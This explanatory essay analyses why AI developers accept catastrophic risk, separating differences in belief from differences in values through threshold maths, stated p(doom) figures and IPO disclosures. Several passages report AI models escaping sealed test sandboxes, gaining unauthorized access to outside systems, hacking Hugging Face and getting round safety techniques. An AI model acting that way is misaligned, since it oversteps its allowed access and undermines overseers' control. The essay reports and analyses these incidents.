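# Why AI developers accept catastrophic risk: differences in belief and differences in values

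## Two different reasons for taking the same risk

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) accept a risk of catastrophe when they keep building more powerful systems even though nobody can rule out a disaster for all of humanity. They can do so for two different reasons. Suppose two companies are each about to train a system more powerful than any before it. The leaders of one think disaster is so unlikely that it hardly affects their decision. The leaders of the other put the chance at one in five and go ahead because they think the possible gain is worth the risk. Anyone who wanted to change their minds would have to argue with the first company about how likely disaster is, and with the second about whether the gain justifies the risk.

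Real AI developers hold both attitudes. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks an AI doomsday is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned much higher figures in interviews. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, puts the range at about 10 to 25% and notes that all three kept building AI anyway.

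### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law has a separate category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Here, a catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Lawmakers also use the word for much smaller harms. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 counts a risk as "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A cyberattack on a power grid could far exceed that threshold without threatening humanity's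 survival or its control over the future.

Worries about the larger kind of catastrophe usually start from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers, users and society at large may intend different things, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, let the context determine whose intentions count. A misaligned chatbot is a nuisance or at worst a local hazard, but a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, could do far more harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to competence, because the more ably a system pursues a badly specified goal, the more harm it can do.

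Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company says it has not reached. Recursive self-improvement could make catastrophe more likely by leaving people less time to check each new generation of models.

People in the field sum all of this up as p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The number means little unless they say what "doom" includes. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, while Amodei gives 25% to things going "really, really badly". Extinction is only one way things could go really badly, so the two might not disagree. Axios also reports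 that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that one person must decide whether to build, and that only two things can happen. If all goes well, the world is better off by an amount B than it would have been without the new system. If catastrophe follows, the world is worse off by an amount L. Call the probability of catastrophe p. Building then carries an expected gain of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL, and it looks worthwhile when

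(1 − p)B > pL.

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + L), and dividing by B + L gives

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still choose to build. It depends only on the ratio of L to B. Someone who counts the loss as equal to the gain has a threshold of 50%. If they count the loss as nine times the gain, the threshold drops to 10%.

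Doctors have used the same reasoning for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, credits the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *The threshold model revisited*, a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease looks for the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The doctor treats if the probability of disease is above the threshold. If we replace "the patient is sick" with "AI goes well" and H with L, the rule becomes to build when 1 − p exceeds 1 / (1 + B/L). This is the developer's inequality, rewritten in terms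 of the probability that AI goes well. The comparison breaks down because doctors can usually take benefits and harms from published evidence, whereas there have been no trials of superintelligence.

Because so little evidence constrains B and L, serious writers reach very different thresholds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive and, in the simplest model, only their life expectancy, which is 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if all goes well. B is then about 1,360 years and L is 40, so building superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that developers first reduce existential risk to a negligible level, for instance below 0.001% per century. Treated as the threshold for a single decision, that figure implies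 that L is nearly 100,000 times as large as B.

Some developers object to this set-up because it treats p as fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is a fair complaint about careless uses of p(doom), but the inequality still applies if we define p as the probability of catastrophe given that this company builds in the way it actually plans to. A careful plan then has a lower p than a reckless one, and the threshold does not change.

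*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which is associated with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its call for a global ban on advanced AI, makes a related complaint that a single p(doom) doesn't show what response from society the speaker assumes. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. The second person's figure would fall a long way if governments acted.

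### The public, Developer A and Developer B

If B = 1, L is the ratio of the loss to the gain. The public puts p at 20% and L at 99. Its threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Its estimate of the risk is twenty times that threshold, so it does not want anyone to build.

Developer A has the same values as the public, so it also counts L as 99 and has a threshold of 1%. It builds because it believes that p is 0.5%.

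Developer B accepts the public's 20% estimate but puts L at only 3. Its threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, so it also builds.

| | Estimate of p | L (with B = 1) | Acceptance threshold | Expected value of building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 20% | 99 | 1% | 0.8 − 19.8 = −19 | Don't build |
| Developer A | 0.5% | 99 | 1% | 0.995 − 0.495 = +0.5 | Build |
| Developer B | 20% | 3 | 25% | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | Build |

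Developer A and the public have a belief gap, meaning they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Developer B and the public have a value gap, meaning they agree on that likelihood but have different acceptance thresholds. Developer A would stop if evidence persuaded it that the public's 20% estimate was right, but the same evidence wouldn't change Developer B's decision because Developer B already holds that estimate.

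A company can differ from the public in both its estimate of p and its values, and sometimes it would not build without both differences. Suppose it believes p is 5% and sets L at 9, which gives a threshold of 10%, so it builds. If it shared the public's values, its threshold would be below 5% and it would not build. It also would not build if it kept its own values but accepted the public's estimate of 20%.

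The word "value" is also a little loose, because a value gap shows that two parties would accept different odds but not why. Developer B's threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain, so it would still be 25% if Developer B counted the loss at the public's full 99 and the gain at 33. Developer B might count the gain that high because it cares more about curing disease than the public does, or because it expects AI to cure more disease, which is a belief about benefits instead of catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, cutting life expectancy after a successful launch from 1,400 years to 60 lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 33% without changing anyone's values.

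### Differences, errors and faults

The gap between Developer A's estimate of the risk and the public's does not by itself show that Developer A is wrong. If the true risk is 0.5%, the public is mistaken, and by its own threshold of 1% it should want Developer A to build.

When two groups estimate a risk differently, it is hard to tell from the gap alone whether either is mistaken. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40 to 60% band. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey had a median of 5%. This gap may not come from an error by either group, since the audience had chosen to attend, the two questions were worded differently, and more than two years of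 rapid progress passed between the surveys.

When developers differ in values, there may be no factual error on either side. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over five years as "intolerable". Developer B departs sharply from that convention. Many would call its threshold unfair to the people who bear the risk, but that is a moral objection, which measuring p cannot resolve.

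Ignorance, meaning a lack of evidence, can accompany a high estimate of risk as easily as a low one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides seen so far, one with a star and two blank. Someone might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3 from those sides, but the evidence shows only that it is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement in the same way, into certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One expert who says 25% may mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with no ignorance, while another may mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost all ignorance.

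Those two experts do not differ in belief, although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. Suppose the second uses a threshold of 1%. The evidence for catastrophe amounts to 0.1%, well below the threshold, but the evidence cannot exclude a 99.7% chance. The expert therefore cannot apply the inequality without first deciding how to treat what nobody knows. This uncertainty may explain some of the public alarm over p(doom). Axios observes that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but passengers would be alarmed to hear that figure from Boeing's head of safety before take-off.

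*The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes one survey of the field as finding that experts disagree about p(doom) partly because they have had different exposure to the main arguments about AI safety. But the survey itself, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't explain every low estimate. Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so someone can take the subject seriously and still give a low estimate.

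People are overconfident when they are more certain than their evidence justifies. Forecasters detect this from a track record. If events to which someone gave a 0.5% chance happen one time in ten, that person is overconfident. There is no such record for human extinction. Developer A could have good grounds for its 0.5% estimate, though a number so close to zero may seem more likely to be overconfident. The public would be overconfident too if it treated its 20% estimate as beyond dispute.

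Developer B is not malicious, since it regards catastrophe as three times as bad as success is good and would stop if its estimate of the risk rose above 25%. A malicious builder would welcome the catastrophe, which makes L negative, and even a slightly negative L pushes the threshold past 100%, so such a builder would go ahead at any odds. Developer B may still be selfish, which is a serious charge but a different one from malice. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

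So far we have assumed that a single company's decisions determine whether an AI catastrophe happens. When there are several developers, we need to distinguish the total risk, which is the probability of a catastrophe, whoever causes it, from the added risk, which is how much one developer's decision to build changes that probability. The added risk can be negative, for instance if a careful company takes the place of a careless one.

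A developer may build AI because it expects others to build it anyway, with a worse result. This motive doesn't fit neatly under either differences in belief or differences in values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states. In the model, both states can expect a race to end in catastrophe and still race, because each fears the other's lead more than the catastrophe.

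## What conduct and public statements can and cannot reveal

One developer may build because it thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and another because it will accept a 20% chance of one. An outsider who watches them buy chips and train models sees no difference. Economists call this an identification problem. Several combinations of belief and value lead to the same behaviour, so an observer cannot infer the combination from the behaviour alone.

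### One choice, many explanations

A developer builds when (1 − p)B > pL. If we divide both sides by (1 − p)B, the rule becomes

(p / (1 − p)) × (L / B) < 1.

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of catastrophe, and L / B is how bad it would be compared with the gain from success. The decision depends only on the product of the two. Take B = 1. Someone who holds p = 1% and L = 99 has odds of 1/99, so the product is 1 and they are at break-even. The same is true of someone with p = 10% and L = 9, and of someone with p = 50% and L = 1. All three would build if the benefits grew a little, and none would if the benefits shrank a little, even though their estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 1% to 50%.

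The standard account of how to read beliefs off choices comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage described an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Building, for instance, leads to great wealth in the states where AI stays under control and to ruin in the others. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey seven postulates, the person chooses as though maximizing expected utility, which we can write for simplicity as the sum

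Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where f(s) is what act f brings about in state s, P is a probability and u is a utility. Only one P fits the person's choices, and only one u once we fix its zero and its unit. So a person who would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry must think rain more likely.

That conclusion holds only if $100 is worth the same to them whether or not it rains. Savage's uniqueness result likewise assumes that the value of each consequence doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Without this assumption, we can multiply all the utilities in each state s by some positive number k(s), divide P(s) by the same k(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The products of probability and utility keep their relative sizes, so we can explain the same choices while attributing different beliefs to the person.

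In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann described this problem to Savage in a letter. A man's wife, whom he loves, needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to live than die. Savage replied that the difficulty was real, but he still defended talking about consequences as if they could be separated from the states in which they occur, even if that meant saying he would not mind being hanged so long as it did no harm to his health or reputation.

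Later economists looked for choices that reveal more. In work that began in 1961, Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about. They prefer to learn early what they would gain in each state, so that they can work towards the better one. AI developers can also influence the outcome. In the two-outcome model, cutting p by one percentage point is worth 0.01(B + L), whatever the initial p. With B = 1, that is 1 for someone who puts L at 99 and 0.02 for someone who puts it at 1, a fiftyfold difference between two people whose decisions to build look identical. A company's spending on safety could therefore show how bad it thinks catastrophe would be. But we would have to know how much the company expects the spending to reduce the risk, and how much it would have spent anyway to keep customers happy.

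In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind supplemented a person's actual choices with hypothetical ones in which the probabilities are given. For AI, this means asking a developer, "Would you still build if you knew the risk was 10%?" A truthful answer shows whether the developer's acceptance threshold is below 10%, because the question fixes the belief about risk. But this method relies on what people say they would do, which economists had hoped to avoid by studying choices.

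### Bets on the end of the world

Offering someone bets is the usual way to find out how likely they think an event is without having to trust their word, but it doesn't work for human extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2040 is worth nothing to someone certain of survival, and nothing to someone certain of extinction, who wouldn't expect to be alive to collect. If a ticket instead pays $100 if humanity survives and costs $90, due in 2040, everyone should take it whatever they believe, because they gain $10 if humanity survives and owe nothing if it doesn't.

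Some people bet on whether the world will end by having the person who doubts it pay in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This arrangement lets Yudkowsky use the money before the catastrophe he expects.

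If Yudkowsky does not care whether he has a dollar now or in 2030, taking the bet implies that he puts p above 50%, because he gains only if his chance of having to repay is below one half. But most people prefer to have money sooner, so they would take the bet at a lower p. Repaying double after thirteen years amounts to paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. A borrower who would otherwise pay a bank 2% above inflation breaks even on the bet at p = 35%, and one who would otherwise pay 5.5% breaks even at p = 0. Someone paying a higher rate on credit card debt would gain from the bet even at p = 0.

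The terms also don't depend on how bad either man thinks extinction would be, so a prepaid bet is useful in principle as evidence of belief. In practice, interest rates, the risk that the borrower won't pay, and the small stakes make the result harder to interpret. Aumann's difficulty also applies, because $200 may mean very little in 2030 if AI has made everyone rich. People also bet for reasons other than profit. Yudkowsky, for example, was partly joking when he said he wanted to use Caplan's record of winning bets to help humanity.

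In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at the whole market for savings instead. People who expect the world to end soon have little reason to save, so widespread fear of extinction should push up real interest rates. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have little reason to save, so high rates would fit either belief.

### Three tests

If conduct in ordinary circumstances cannot separate the causes, we can ask developers what they believe, or watch what happens when their circumstances change.

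The simplest way to find out whether developers accept the risk because of their beliefs or their values is to ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is. A developer who honestly estimates a 0.5% chance and builds AI may have the public's values, while one who says 20% and builds it either has different values or believes that refusing to build would not help.

If the evidence changed while incentives stayed the same, we could tell Developer A from Developer B by how they acted, even if neither was honest. Convincing evidence that p is 20% would make Developer A stop, but Developer B would continue.

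Changing the incentives but not the evidence has the opposite effect. If new rules make each company weigh the loss as heavily as the public does, L is 99 for all of them. Developer B's threshold falls from 25% to 1%, so B stops. Developer A already counted the loss at 99, so its decision doesn't change. The company that differs from the public in both belief and values stops in either case.

| | Estimate of p | L (with B = 1) | If evidence raises p to 20% | If incentives raise L to 99 |
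|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.5% | 99 | Stops | Builds |
| Developer B | 20% | 3 | Builds | Stops |
| A company that differs in both | 5% | 9 | Stops | Stops |

Real incentives are cruder than this. No court can collect damages after human extinction, so lawmakers mostly have to act on B, by taxing profits or withholding licences. A heavy enough tax would stop Developer A too. A fair test would remove only the developer's gains that the public doesn't share.

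Evidence and incentives also tend to change together. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies asked Washington to back tools for controlling the pace of AI development, after reports that two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Such an escape is evidence about the models, but it also brings political pressure. If a company slowed down afterwards, we could not tell whether it was responding to the evidence or the pressure. Incentives may also change what people believe, if they talk themselves into the estimate that suits them. And a developer that builds only because its rivals do might not change course under either test, yet stop as soon as the rivals did.

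### How to read a stated risk

Clean experiments are rare, so most of what outsiders know about developers' beliefs comes from what developers say. But a stated probability of catastrophe is nearly useless unless readers also know what event it refers to, what period it covers, what conditions it assumes, whether it includes everyone's AI or only the speaker's, and what probability would make the speaker stop.

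Reports of a risk estimate often change the event it refers to. Axios reported that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his range as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Someone who read the second description would think Amodei more pessimistic about extinction than someone who read the first would.

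The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A risk of 10% per decade, if it stayed constant, would come to 41% over fifty years, so two people who say 10% and 41% may agree about the risk and only have different periods in mind.

Some estimates of the chance of catastrophe assume that another event happens first. Someone who sees a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2035, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if that happens, can truthfully give 30% or, leaving aside other routes to disaster, 6%. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, plots many people's figures on one scale, with a caution against comparing them directly because the conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. It groups people by whether they think anyone can control AI from outside, which is probably more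 informative than the numbers.

An executive who puts the total risk of catastrophe at 20% may believe that their company raises that risk, lowers it or makes no difference. An estimate of the risk the company adds would show which of these they believe. Unless they also name a threshold, we don't know how much risk they would consider too much.

In September 2026 an engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the replies from Coxon's former colleagues. One of them, Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger named no condition, so the estimate presumably allows for whatever governments and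 companies will actually do. The word "AI" suggests that it covers the total risk, not just Anthropic's contribution. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, but not whether it makes the risk larger or smaller, or how high the risk would have to be for Anthropic to be obliged to stop.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried. This is a claim about other people's beliefs, and it covers a wider range of outcomes over a vaguer period, with no numerical estimate.

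Newport reads the replies as an admission that Anthropic's staff are building something they think may kill everyone and have no interest in stopping. They wrote something close to the first claim, but Newport infers the second from their conduct. This inference faces the identification problem, because staff who think that their leaving would only hand the work to someone less careful would write the same posts and stay in their jobs.

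### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that talking about existential risk did Anthropic little harm for five years, because its willingness to name the danger set it apart from its competitors. That willingness also helped Anthropic recruit people such as Coxon, who had joined for its safety reputation.

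Some evidence counts against the related suspicion that leading companies talk up the danger to get regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. Any rule with a fixed compliance cost is somewhat harder for small companies to afford, but California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that California considered in 2024. Companies that wanted regulation as a barrier to entry would have had reason to support it.

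Marketing cannot be the whole explanation either. In a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The heads of much larger technology companies have mostly dismissed the danger, which would be odd if fear were generally good for business. Fear might still help a newcomer that sells itself on safety. Newport, a harsh critic of these companies, doesn't think money explains their behaviour. He argues that they could abandon the riskiest kind of AI agent with almost no effect on projected revenue, and guesses that they persist because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

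Developers also have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Investors may avoid a company whose managers expect a disaster, and a plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury a chief executive's written estimate that the chance of one is 20%. Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*).

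Because speakers have motives both to overstate and to understate the risk, we cannot correct a stated figure simply by adjusting it up or down. It is more useful to consider the audience. A safety-minded company has little to lose by warning potential recruits, and any company has little to lose by reassuring investors. A warning to investors, or an admission that a lawyer advised against, deserves more weight. So does a resignation, because the person gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. However, a resignation shows only that the risk exceeded that person's own threshold, not what their employer believed.

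The number of people who see a warning does not indicate how well informed its author is. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly a million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones.

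### What companies tell investors

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must publish a prospectus that sets out what could go wrong. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight in June 2026, both leading developers published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

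In its prospectus, made public on October 26, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges, as Nolan reports, that people inside the company share this concern. It says that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so misaligned models could undermine the work meant to catch them. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. A catastrophic incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

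*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights another admission by Anthropic, that its success depends largely on having the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

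The State of AI treats the prospectus as a more consequential warning than the company's earlier ones, because managers are legally answerable for it. This is only partly right, because risk factors also protect companies from later liability, as Wang (2026) explains in a Reuters report on SpaceX's filing. Omitting a danger can expose a company to liability, while including one does it little harm, so a cautious lawyer would include extinction even if the managers thought it a one-in-a-thousand chance. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

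The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its alarm. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but by Mills's count the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400. The content is more revealing. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors. Standard legal caution alone doesn't explain such warnings, or other technology companies would have written them too.

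Even so, the warnings contain little of the information a reader should look for. The quoted passages give no probability of catastrophe and no time period. They do mention conditions, such as misuse or a high degree of autonomy. They also distinguish between the company's own models and everyone else's. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), for example, quotes a warning about incidents that Anthropic's models "do not cause". No passage mentions a level of risk at which the company would stop. Anyone who wants a number has to go back to interviews and social media posts, where people risk least by giving one.

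The prospectus also describes the developer's private L, whereas a value gap depends on how the developer's L compares with the public's. Chakravorti objects that the document covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everybody else. When the company writes that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, it goes on to list safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business, which is the kind of disclosure securities law requires.

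*Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the shares sold above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and made this the largest IPO on record. The high price doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. If everyone dies, it makes no difference whether someone held Anthropic stock or cash, so buyers can ignore that possibility when they decide what to pay. The price does reflect the risk of smaller disasters that would bankrupt the company but leave its shareholders alive.

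OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It submitted a draft confidentially in June, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the offering in the first half of 2027. Once the prospectus is public, readers will be able to compare two companies that sell similar products under the same law. If OpenAI's lawyers leave out extinction, or add a probability, that difference will be more informative than anything in either filing alone.

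### Whether the numbers mean anything

All of this assumes that a stated probability is worth interpreting. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should disregard such figures because nothing supports them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median professional-grade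 forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph of the results.

A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right either. The essay compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence if they answered different questions, and roughly a hundred thousand if they answered the same ones. Even the smaller number is more than a person could make. Someone who badly overestimates the chance of rare disasters can therefore look like an excellent forecaster all their life.

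The essay makes a strong case against basing laws on anybody's p(doom), but its argument has much less force when we use the figure to understand the person who gave it. Suppose a bus driver thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the brakes will fail and sets off with a full load of passengers. Even if the driver knows nothing about brakes and the true risk is one in a million, we have learned something about how the driver treats passengers. The essay objects only to using forecasts in public policy, and it accepts that they may help companies and other private decision makers.

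A developer that builds despite estimating the risk at p must have a threshold of at least p, so its L / B can be no higher than (1 − p) / p. For an estimate of 20%, the ceiling is 4. If the developer's estimate swung from 5% one day to 40% the next, the ceiling would fall from 19 to 1.5, but both are far below the public's assumed ratio of 99. A developer that builds while sincerely estimating the risk above 1% therefore does not share the 1% threshold that this ratio implies.

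The calculation fails if the developer doesn't believe that stopping would remove the risk. Suppose it expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if it builds and a 22% chance if it leaves the field to its rivals. A developer who put L at 99, or even at a million, could then justify building, so we couldn't infer from the 20% how much risk it is willing to accept.

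## Developers who judge catastrophe unlikely

A developer who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has a reason to build whether or not rivals do. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, even someone who counts the loss as 900 times the gain should go ahead.

Yann LeCun is the best known of the researchers who put the risk very low. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom are now deeply worried about AI. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Despite the headline, he used the phrase "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents,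 and calls such incidents "totally preventable".

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites an earlier post in which LeCun put p(doom) below 1%, and interprets this as "effectively zero". Those are different claims. Someone who sets L at 99 would find building only just justified at a risk of 0.9%, but easily justified at a risk of one in a million.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says there is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, and that predictions that it will are irresponsible and have no basis in science (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). His estimate covers only a few years, so someone could agree with it and still be very worried about 2045. More broadly, Huang thinks the industry can manage the risks if it keeps advancing quickly and makes products secure before releasing them, according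 to Kumar in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models, so Huang has an obvious interest in those companies not slowing down.

Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, put the probability of "everyone dead in 10 years" at 1e-6, or one in a million, and the probability of everyone being dead in 100 years at "much less than 100%". *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a critical essay whose draft Achiam checked for major errors, quotes the statement. The essay gives no date for it but takes the ten years to end in 2032, which would date the statement to 2022.

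Achiam's one-in-a-million estimate therefore covers only one narrow event. It excludes scenarios in which AI has taken control but people are still alive, or in which extinction has become unavoidable but hasn't happened yet. Achiam has also said that the risk of extinction is real and that people should reduce it. In March 2024 he called total doomerism baseless, but unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible", especially when it rests on LeCun's authority.

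Even for the narrow event, one in a million is hard to defend. Suppose three things must happen for AI to kill everyone within ten years: someone builds an AI capable of it, people lose control of that AI, and it then kills everyone. If each step has a 1% chance given the steps before it, the overall chance is one in a million. So Achiam would have to be 99% sure that people would keep control even of an AI that could kill everyone, and just as sure that each of the other steps would not happen.

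The essay objects that nobody can be so confident in their own model of the world. If Achiam allowed a 1% chance that his whole way of thinking about AI was mistaken, and a 1% risk of extinction in that case, the total risk would be at least one in 10,000. That is a hundred times his estimate, but still far too low to stop anyone willing to accept a 1% risk.

OpenAI now associates Achiam more with uncertainty than with confidence. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, describes a paper that Achiam co-wrote on AI and international security. Baker summarizes it as arguing that the range of possible effects is unusually wide and that this uncertainty is itself a strategic risk. Given its subject, the paper doesn't show whether Achiam has revised the one-in-a-million figure.

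### The arguments for a low estimate

People who think catastrophe is unlikely mostly rely on some mixture of three claims: AI is a tool that people can control, it will improve slowly enough for them to correct mistakes, and it will have no drive to seize power.

The investor Marc Andreessen put the first claim bluntly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, any harm comes from a careless designer or a malicious user. LeCun interprets this year's incidents the same way. He told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the people who built leaky sandboxes. The journalist Franzen (2026) takes a similar view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and worries more about people who use AI to oppress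 and kill other people.

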